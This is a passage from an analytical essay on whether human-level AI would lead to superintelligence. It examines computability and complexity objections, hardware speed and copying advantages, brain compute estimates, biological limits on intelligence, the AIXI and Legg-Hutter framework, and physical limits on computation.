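One reply is that AI need not model a brain. Chalmers notes that machine learning and artificial evolution could reach intelligence by a very different route from ours, without anyone first understanding how human thinking works. Landgrebe and Smith answer that machine learning finds regularities in a sample, so it works well only if the sample is representative of what comes later. A long enough record of dice throws is representative of future throws, but a record of human conversation isn't representative of future conversation, because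 people keep changing what they talk about and how. For example, a program couldn't have learned from text written before 2020 how people would be talking about lockdowns a few months later.

Their argument therefore has testable consequences. Their earlier paper, *There is no general AI* (2019), argued that a Turing machine could never master the variety of human dialogue and so could not pass the Turing test. Six years later, GPT-4.5 passed one in the San Diego experiment. The conversations lasted only five minutes, and Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that mastering dialogue takes more than that. Still, the result casts doubt on the view that the obstacle is mathematical.

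Language models can also cope with some things that were absent from their training data. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences, which it mostly did. A person who had missed the news in the first half of 2020 would have learnt about lockdowns in much the same way, from conversation. Children, too, learn to talk from a limited sample of a changing language. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a child isn't running an algorithm. That may be true, but their argument then depends on the claim that brains do something no computer can imitate, which complexity alone doesn't establish.

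Their argument about emulation also has a gap. Weather models can't predict whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day next year, but they can produce realistic weather. Similarly, a brain emulation would soon drift away from what the original person would have said and done, but it would still succeed if everything it did was something the person might have done.

Arkady Plotnitsky, another of Chalmers's critics, had objected more mildly that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers allowed one century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for whatever else inside neurons matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough guesses, but they are finite, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires that the job could never be finished.

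### A proof that nobody could train it

In the most recent of the mathematical arguments, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues concede nearly everything that the other critics deny. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation, and that a program which behaves like a person therefore exists. But they claim to prove that nobody can find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

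Their proof belongs to complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and intractable if no method does.

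Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something that people do in that situation. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any method of learning that anyone will ever invent. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

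Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the score a program would get by choosing at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A's score has to exceed it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, random choice scores 25%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr Ingenia needs a program that scores 25.01%. She doesn't have to find one every time, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible either.

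The Ingenia Theorem states that this task is intractable. Its proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get a source of examples, each a string of digits with a label of 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field.

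Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning. You could run it on the examples from the puzzle, then test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did better than a coin toss, you'd know a perfect program exists. If it kept failing, you could be almost sure none does. Her method would then solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look impressive but goes wrong in an astronomical number of situations.

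*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that D, on which the theorem depends, changes its meaning between the story and the proof. In the story, D is a record of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's puzzles, and then running it on them would produce no contradiction. The proof does establish that no method can learn every learnable-looking pattern, but computer scientists have known something close to that since the 1980s.

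Guerzhoy shows how badly the proof fails by replacing human behaviour with a different task. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so the same proof would show that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. Yet neural networks have classified these photographs well since 2012. The proof would even show that learning to tell dark pictures from light ones is intractable.

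Problems that are hard in the worst case can often be solved in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a neural network with only two hidden units and one output. Deciding whether any setting of its weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights, because the examples they care about are not the worst ones.

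Human behaviour has many patterns that a learner can exploit. People who play chess make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. A learning method with suitable built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, can do well on such data even if it does badly on arbitrary data. For example, convolutional networks suit photographs because they apply the same feature detectors to every part of an image. Children also learn human behaviour from examples, presumably helped by brains that evolved to do so.

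Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by appealing to people's ability to carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output is practically impossible to predict. A spy encrypting messages with a secret key is an example of human behaviour that no learner could predict without the key. But no other person could predict the encrypted text either, so this is a strange test of human-like ability. Repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of how people behave and a proof that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and nobody else has shown it. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* sensibly concludes that the existence of suitable weights doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

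Behaving like people is also different from being as able as people. A chess engine plays far better than any grandmaster but is a poor guide to what a grandmaster would play. Even a correct proof that nobody can train a convincing imitation of a person would not rule out machines that solve the same problems by other methods.

### Minds, cost and capability

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) classifies doubts about language models by the limit they invoke. A task may be uncomputable or take too long, or the system may be unable to learn it or to represent the solution. Critics in a fifth group think calling the machine intelligent is a category error. A coarser sorting is enough for the argument about superintelligence.

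| Objection | Target | What would follow if it were right |
|---|---|---|
| Searle; Seth | Minds | Machines could match people at every task and still understand or feel nothing |
| Thagard | Cost | Some materials would be too slow or use too much energy to be practical |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Cost | A human-like program would exist, but nobody could find it by training |
| Lucas and Penrose | Capability | Digital computers would miss some mathematical truths that people can see |
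| Landgrebe and Smith | Capability | No computer would ever reach the human level |

Only the two objections about capability contradict Harris's first premise in the sense his conclusion needs. Lucas and Penrose's argument requires us to be certain that we are consistent, and we don't seem to have that certainty. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that a complex system can do anything a computer can't. The objections about cost allow that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they are relevant to whether people will ever build it.

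The objections about resources and capability all apply to reaching the human level as well. If one of them were right, it would explain why machines never match us, but not why a machine that had matched us should stop there. Thagard's objection may be an exception, because a system with barely enough resources to match a person may not have enough to do much better.

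## What can computers do that brains cannot?

A system that reasons, plans and explains exactly as well as a typical person might still far outperform that person, because it could read a shelf of books in a minute, work through every night of the year and send a duplicate of itself to another city. These abilities come from the hardware, so the system would have them without being any better at reasoning. If their combined advantage is large enough, the first human-level AI will be a superintelligence from the start, which is the second reading of "implies".

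Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over the biological kind, and argue that all six grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | What a computer can do | What people have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Reading and talking, a few words a second |
| Internal processing speed | Think faster, or along more lines at once, on better hardware | Neurons that fire a few hundred times a second at most |
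| Working memory and memorisation | Keep whole books available at once and memorise large parts of the internet | Room for about seven items in mind |
| Substrate independence | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | One brain for life |
| Lossless replication | Copy, save, pause and restart both the program and its memories | Children, who have to learn everything again |
| Sharing of experience | Exchange raw experience, or the changes that each copy made in response to it | Teaching |

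### Is a computer a million times faster?

Harris thinks that speed alone would take human-level AI far beyond human ability. He imagines a machine no cleverer than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he infers that the machine would think a million times faster than the team and so do 20,000 years of human-level work in a week (a million weeks is about 19,000 years).

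Electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. The clock in a modern chip ticks about two billion times a second. Human neurons have briefly reached about 450 firings a second, but their average rate is far lower. Signals in electronic devices travel at around 100 million metres a second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), while the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. At these speeds, a nerve signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and an electronic signal travels 150 kilometres in the same time. A signal could therefore cross a computer the size of a city as quickly as a nerve signal crosses a brain.

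But a machine with parts a million times faster doesn't necessarily think a million times faster, because a brain makes up for its slow parts by having an enormous number of them work at once. If the machine has only a millionth as many parts working at once, it gets no more done per second than the brain does. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can complete about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, or roughly 600,000 per clock tick.

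Computers also use only about 20% of their power for computing, according to the same paper, and the rest for moving data. Moving data slows language models badly, because they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the strengths of its connections) from memory. If a model has 50 billion weights of one byte each and the chip can fetch three trillion bytes a second, the model can write at most 60 tokens a second for any one user, and the chip's clock ticks about 30 million times per token. The chip can use the same fetched weights for many users at once, so it's much easier to run dozens of conversations side by side than to run one conversation dozens of times faster.

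Large models usually write 50 to 200 tokens a second, though some exceed 1,000 on special chips. At 100 tokens a second, a model produces about 4,500 English words a minute. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for a spoken presentation that an audience can follow comfortably. The model is about 28 times as fast as the speaker and 38 times as fast as the typist.

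The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister also measure human performance in bits. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so a typist who strikes ten keys a second produces about ten bits a second. They find similar rates in tasks that depend little on finger movement. One champion studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion had taken in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. Other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of 0s and 1s to between 28 and 45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. They conclude that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. The model produces 375 bits a second, counted in the same way as the typist's output.

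Neither number measures the speed of thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the 10 bits cover only what changes the outcome of a task. The count includes which key someone strikes, but not how hard they strike it or what their brain did to choose it. If a mathematician thinks for a month and writes down one line, only the line counts. Zheng and Meister themselves calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second.

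A fairer test is how long a model and a person each take to finish the same task equally well. A model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a question takes five minutes at 100 tokens a second. It is twelve times faster than someone who takes an hour, but slower than someone who sees the answer at once.

The machine's lead is much larger in reading than in writing. A chip can process many words of a book at once because they are all available from the start, whereas each word of a reply depends on the words before it. If "several books in seconds" means three books of 100,000 words each in ten seconds, the model reads 1.8 million words a minute, thousands of times faster than people.

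On current kinds of hardware, Harris's figure is too high by a factor of tens of thousands for work that must be done one step at a time. Future hardware could narrow that gap, but the first human-level system might also need so much computing power that it thinks no faster than a person. In 1997, IBM needed a special supercomputer to beat the world chess champion, and ordinary computers given the same time were much weaker.

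### How much computing does a brain do?

How many human-level systems a data centre could run, and how fast, depends on how much computing each one needs. Joseph Carlsmith studied what we can learn about this from the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

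Carlsmith relies most on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. When a signal reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. A program can represent this with one addition. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, so these additions would take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Modeling each signal may take more than one addition, and the program must also work out when each neuron fires and how the connections change with learning. With allowances for all this, he finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second is enough.

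Carlsmith's second method starts from a machine that already does part of the brain's job. One neural network labels photographs about as accurately as people do, using 10⁹ FLOP for each one. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. In his middle case, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because the network handles unusual pictures worse than people do. He also assumes that labelling photographs takes up 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the whole brain's. Scaling up to the whole brain gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. He admits that he more or less made up some of these inputs, and reports a colleague's doubt about whether it makes sense to treat the network as doing a fraction of the brain's work.

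The other two methods are rougher. One starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. At that minimum, the brain's power supply could power about 10²² erasures a second, which suggests an upper limit on its computation. The other compares traffic between neurons with traffic inside computers and gives between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith hadn't checked this estimate himself.

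Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match the human brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low numbers. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers puts the requirement much higher, at 10²¹, and calls even that an underestimate, according to *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*.

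A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, a size that companies had reached by 2024, can in theory perform 10²⁰ FLOP a second. That is enough for 100,000 brains on Carlsmith's middle estimate, between 1,000 and ten million across his range, and a tenth of one brain on Dettmers's estimate. Real programs run below the theoretical maximum, and memory may run out before processing power does. One neuroscientist simulating a brain had no room to store its connections, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program recalculated them at every time step.

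All these numbers depend on having the right software. They are estimates of what would be enough to do what a brain does, and a machine that worked differently might need much less. The language models that Chen and colleagues consider human-level already run in very large numbers at once. If Chen and colleagues are right, Dettmers's figure can't be a minimum for human-level AI, whether or not it is accurate for brains.

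### Copying a mind and pooling what it learns

Computer storage is cheap. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* gives an upper limit for the brain's memory of about 60 terabytes (10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each), which fits on a few hard disks. Working memory, the information people can hold in mind while using it, is even more limited. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate of seven items, give or take two. A lawyer who suspects that a clause on page 12 of a contract conflicts with one on page 900 has to turn back and check. A language model can process both pages at once, along with every page between them, though it may still miss the conflict.

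Computers can copy everything a model has learned, which brains cannot do. Training a surgeon takes decades, and training a second one takes just as long. A model with a trillion one-byte weights may take months and a lot of money to train, but a network connection carrying 50 billion bytes a second can send a copy to another machine in 20 seconds. The owner can also save a copy with all its memories, pause it for a year, or return it to an earlier state. An engineer can't forget having designed a bridge in order to check the design afresh, but a model's owner can restore the model to its state before it began the design and have it check the result. The restored copy will probably miss the same errors, so its check is less useful than a second engineer's.

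Copies of a neural network can also pool what they learn. Suppose three copies study different data, which lead them to change the strength of the same connection by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. All three copies then apply the average change, +0.02, and do the same for every other connection. Each copy now has some of what all three learned. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits this way. The highest figure for speech in Zheng and Meister's survey is about 39 bits a second, and at that rate a person would have to talk for about 800 years to convey a trillion bits. Most of those bits may be of little use, but the gap is very large.

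MIT Sloan reports Hinton's claim that whenever one copy of a model learns anything, all the others know it. That claim is too strong for most current products. Developers average changes across many chips during training, but the weights normally stay fixed once people are using the model. If one copy finds a better way to fill in a tax form, the others usually don't learn it until the developer trains them on that copy's records. Records of someone else's decisions can also mislead. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a model that learned from the files might wrongly treat the drug as a cause of death. Genewein and colleagues mention this general problem as a limit on learning from shared experience.

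Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains why brains can't pool learning like this. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that the same program gives the same results on any of them. This precision takes a lot of energy, but it makes the program immortal, because it can run on another chip if the first one fails. Analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying voltages, could instead learn to exploit its own quirks and would need very little power. But its connection strengths would be useless on a machine with different quirks, so its knowledge would be lost when it failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and brains do it too. Averaging two people's synapses would make no sense, because no synapse in one brain corresponds exactly to one in the other.

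A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger one imitate its outputs, which Hinton compares to education, "a slow and painful process". He also says that nobody has found a way to train analog hardware that works as well at large scale as backpropagation, the standard method for digital networks. He concludes that digital systems are probably far better than biological ones at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. His argument supports the claim about knowledge better than the claim about intelligence, since someone who has read a thousand times as much as you isn't necessarily better at working out what to do.

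### How much work could the copies do?

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a human-level system, each working at ten times human speed. They run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. In a year they do

100,000 × 10 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 4.38 million person-years of work.

On Carlsmith's middle figure, this would take ten data centres of the size described above.

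Together, the copies do as much thinking as Harris's machine, because 100,000 copies at ten times human speed make a million. In one week they do 19,000 years of thinking, but each copy experiences only ten weeks. This doesn't matter if the job is to check 100,000 separate legal contracts, but 100,000 copies may be little faster than a few at developing a theory in which every step depends on the one before. The DeepMind standard for superintelligence asks for more than 200,000 years of expert labour in about a year. The copies would do about a million, but whether many ordinary minds can add up to a superior one is a separate question.

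The number of copies would also grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same job to a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. They think spending may not keep rising at this rate, but the other two factors alone would still cut the cost of running a fixed system to about a quarter each year. The table applies both rates to the 4.38 million person-years.

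| Years later | Tenfold growth | Fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 million | 4.4 million |
| 1 | 44 million | 18 million |
| 3 | 4.4 billion | 280 million |
| 5 | 440 billion | 4.5 billion |

About 3.6 billion people have jobs today. The copies would outnumber them within three years in the first column and within five in the second.

Genewein and colleagues stress that each growth rate is uncertain and that the errors multiply. The true overall rate could be well above or below tenfold a year, and over ten years, tenfold annual growth produces a total about 10,000 times larger than fourfold growth does. Prices suggest that costs are falling faster than their fourfold figure. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of between five and 13 a year, depending on the study, though some of that drop comes from companies undercutting each other.

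The table also assumes that the company keeps running the same system. If it switches each year to a better one that needs ten times as much computing, tenfold yearly growth in its computing will give it better copies but not more of them. It may have to switch if, for example, other people's newer systems are attacking its computers. The company might instead use the extra computing for research.

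### What brains do better

The brain runs on about 20 watts. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs around 140 megawatts, including cooling, or 1,400 watts per chip. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, one chip matches the brain's computing, so the computer uses about 70 times as much power as the brain. *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure of about 1,000 watts. Both figures assume that someone has found the right algorithms.

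Even so, the electricity would cost only about $3.40 a day for 1,400 watts at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip would add perhaps $20 a day if it sells for $30,000 and lasts four years. The total is far below a professional's daily wages in a rich country. Genewein and colleagues agree with Hinton that analog computing could in principle use less energy than digital.

Brains also learn from far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, trained on about five million games. Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000. These comparisons somewhat overstate how efficiently the brain learns, because they leave out the hundreds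 of millions of years over which evolution shaped it.

A computer can make up for slow learning by training on more data, but only where it can get more. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but if a disease has only 30 recorded cases, neither a doctor nor a machine can generate others. In such fields, a system would need to learn as efficiently as a person to be as good as one, and faster hardware wouldn't help it much.

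According to Genewein and colleagues, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that even the slowness of human communication may be an advantage. He compares how much a system can process internally with how much it can take in or send out. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing speed and Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second for its output, a brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations for every bit it sends out. An H100 chip on a fast network, sending 400 billion bits a second, performs about 2,500 operations per bit. People can't pass on everything they know, so they have to work out what matters and put it briefly. An engineer explaining why a bridge fell says that the bolts had rusted, but a machine that could send the position of every piece of steel might never need the concept of rust.

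Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, though they leave open whether this is enough. Engineers could also deliberately give a machine a narrow channel. They already build networks that must compress an image into a small number of values and then reconstruct it, which forces the network to find what the image's parts have in common. Giving people a wide channel would be much harder. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* recounts Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that someone typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might eventually communicate about as fast as someone making a phone call.

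## Is human intelligence near the upper limit?

Harris illustrated his third premise, that people are nowhere near a peak of intelligence, by imagining a line with a chicken near one end, his audience further along, and the exceptionally quick mathematician John von Neumann a little beyond them. Harris thought it overwhelmingly likely that the line continued far past von Neumann. But these three points don't show where the line ends, because they would be in the same places even if nothing much cleverer than von Neumann were possible.

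The picture also assumes that intelligence falls on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises this "linear model", on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. A brilliant score on an IQ test, for example, doesn't guarantee ability at other kinds of tasks. Harris's argument can hold without the line, though, because a machine that did better than every person at almost every task would count as a superintelligence even if nobody could agree on how to rank a chess champion against a diplomat.

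### What limits the size of a brain?

Three million years ago, our ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, while ours average about 1,350. Each further increase had several disadvantages.

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Human babies are born with brains less than a third of adult size, but birth is still harder for us than for other apes. Some anthropologists think that the energy a pregnant woman can supply limits the baby's size before her pelvis does.

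The adult brain uses 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day, which is around a fifth of what a person eats. A brain twice the size would need roughly twice as much. People with a supermarket nearby could eat the extra food, but a forager might have starved in a bad season. All this energy ends up as heat, which the blood has to carry away because neurons work badly when they are only a few degrees too warm.

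Wiring may be the hardest problem for a bigger brain. Signals travel between neurons along long fibres called axons. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre with four times the cross-section. Signals in a bigger brain have further to travel, so either they arrive later or the fibres take up more room, which pushes the neurons further apart. In 2000, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared mammals from shrews to elephants and found that the volume of white matter, which is mostly axons, grows as the 1.23rd power of the volume of grey matter, which holds the cell bodies. Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by about 2.35.

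The neuroscientist Michel Hofman modelled such drawbacks mathematically and concluded in *Evolution of the Human Brain* (2014) that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. In his models, processing power peaks at two to three times the present human brain size. Beyond that, extra wiring and slower communication reduce processing power more than the extra neurons increase it. His models leave more room for improvement than his conclusion suggests, since an earlier tripling in brain size, from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, took our ancestors from chipping stones to building particle accelerators.

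Brain size is also only one factor in intelligence. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as ours but has about a third as many neurons in its cortex. So a limit on how large a brain can usefully grow doesn't limit how well someone could organise one.

Hofman's work does support the more modest idea that human brains are near a local optimum, a design that almost any small change would make worse. Natural selection tends towards such designs among animals that have to be born, find food and keep cool, and it favours those that leave the most descendants. It therefore works against a cleverer brain if the animals that have it leave fewer surviving children.

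### The first species to get there

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Brains evolve over hundreds of thousands of years, while a species that can accumulate technology transforms its way of life in a few thousand. So the first species just clever enough to accumulate technology will build cities across the planet before its brain has had time to improve much further.

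The dates fit fairly well with the idea that humans were only just intelligent enough to develop civilization. Modern humans appeared around 300,000 years ago, or 12,000 generations at 25 years each. Farming began some 480 generations ago and writing about 200, so evolution has had little time to adapt our brains to mathematics or engineering since people first needed them. But 96% of our species' history passed before farming began. If early humans were as intelligent as we are, something else delayed farming, perhaps an unstable climate or a small population, and our species may have been more intelligent than civilization required.

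The argument is also incomplete. It places us near the bottom of the range of species that could build a civilisation, but it doesn't show how wide that range is. Even if brains could get only slightly better than ours, the first species to build a civilisation would still be barely intelligent enough to do so.

Genetic differences among people give some idea of how much room there is above current human intelligence. Thousands of genetic variants affect how well people do on intelligence tests, each by a tiny amount. The physicist Stephen Hsu pointed out in *On the Genetic Architecture of Intelligence and Other Quantitative Traits* (2014) that nobody has close to all the favourable ones. If there were 1,000 variants with equal effects, and each person had an even chance of carrying the better version of each, the average person would carry 500 of the better versions. The standard deviation,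 a measure of spread, would be √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. Somebody cleverer than all but one in 30,000 people would carry about 563, and somebody with all 1,000 would be about 32 standard deviations above average.

That is nominally an IQ of about 575, but the number is meaningless because IQ only describes where someone stands among other people. The sum is also valid only if the effects keep adding up. Some variants probably interfere with each other, and others probably improve thinking but harm health. Chicken breeders have tested how far such effects can add up. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised meat chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the older strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2 kilograms. Selection had moved the whole flock far beyond the original range, but modern meat chickens are also prone to lameness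 and heart failure. If intelligence works at all like weight, von Neumann was far below the limit of what human genes could produce, though a much better brain might come with serious health problems.

### Do the same limits apply to machines?

Few of these biological constraints apply to computers. Childbirth doesn't limit the size of a data centre, and its owner can buy more power and build a bigger cooling system. The limits that shaped human thinking are also looser for computers. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) identifies three such limits, on time, computation and communication. The paper derives much of what we admire in human intelligence from these limits, including learning from few examples, breaking problems into parts and building on the discoveries of earlier generations.

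On this view, people may be very good at thinking with the limited cognitive resources they have. Edge's *HUMANS* describes work on how a rational agent should act when its cognitive resources are limited, and links it to bounded optimality, an idea the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for AI. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware in the same environment.

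A human mind might be as good as any mind that could run on the same hardware, the human brain, and a larger machine could still beat it. If one machine can run every program that another can, at least as fast, then the best score that any program can reach on it is at least as high. How much the larger machine could gain depends on the task. It would gain nothing at noughts and crosses, because an ordinary person can already learn to play perfectly, but it could gain a great deal at designing a drug, where nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of the possible molecules.

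The biological limits on human intelligence are poor evidence of a general ceiling. They explain why human intelligence evolved no further, but most of them come from the properties of living tissue and the demands of a forager's life.

### A scale with a top

To ask how far people are from the best possible intelligence, one needs a definition that applies to people, machines and anything else. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, and both later helped to write *From AGI to ASI*. They scored an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

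Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence score of the agent π.
- E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1.
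- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 5 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. A second agent that earns 0.6 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second scores 0.075 + 0.03125 = 0.10625. The first agent scores higher because the simple environment counts four times as much. The real sum has infinitely many terms, so an agent can score well only by doing well at a very wide range of tasks.

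Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It starts by giving shorter hypotheses more weight, drops those that conflict with what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. For example, after seeing 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 it would consider both "keep alternating" and "alternate six times, then print 1s for ever". If the second rule takes eight more bits to write down, AIXI gives it 1/256 of the weight of the first. AIXI also explores without needing a separate rule, because maximizing total reward can mean giving up some reward now for information that will bring more later. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but none can get a higher weighted total across all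 environments.

No computer can run AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce an answer, which is known as the halting problem. Computers can run approximations that improve with more computing power, but crude ones quickly become impractical because each extra bit of program length roughly doubles the number of programs to test. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a more sophisticated approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man.

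AIXI shows that the idea of a most intelligent agent makes sense, but we can't use it to work out how far below the top people are, because nobody can calculate a person's score either. Even if someone could, the score would depend on Legg and Hutter's arbitrary choice of reference computer, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, however stupid, one reference computer puts its score almost at the top of the scale and another puts it almost at the bottom. An ordinary programming language would presumably give more sensible rankings, but there is no agreed rule for choosing one.

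AIXI also has unlimited computing power, which no physical machine will ever have. The mathematics leaves open whether a physical machine, though far below AIXI, could be far above us or would be unable to get much beyond us with practical resources.

### How much computing does physics allow?

Physicists can calculate some of the limits. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, around 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

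The H100 chip draws up to 700 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit answer turns 32 bits into 16, which loses about 16 bits. By Landauer's principle, this requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or about 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in total. The chip uses around 15 million times as much, so engineers could double its efficiency nearly 24 times before reaching the limit.

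They will probably never get that far with ordinary circuits, which also erase many intermediate results. If a multiplication involves 10,000 erasures, the gap falls to about 24,000. However, the limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything by working in reversible steps. Brains are also far from the limit. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle estimate, then each one uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, over 400,000 times the minimum for a 16-bit multiplication.

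Bremermann's limit is much higher. It combines Einstein's relation between mass and energy with the quantum relation between energy and frequency to give a maximum of mc²/h bits a second for a computer of mass m, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close, so the limit has little practical use.

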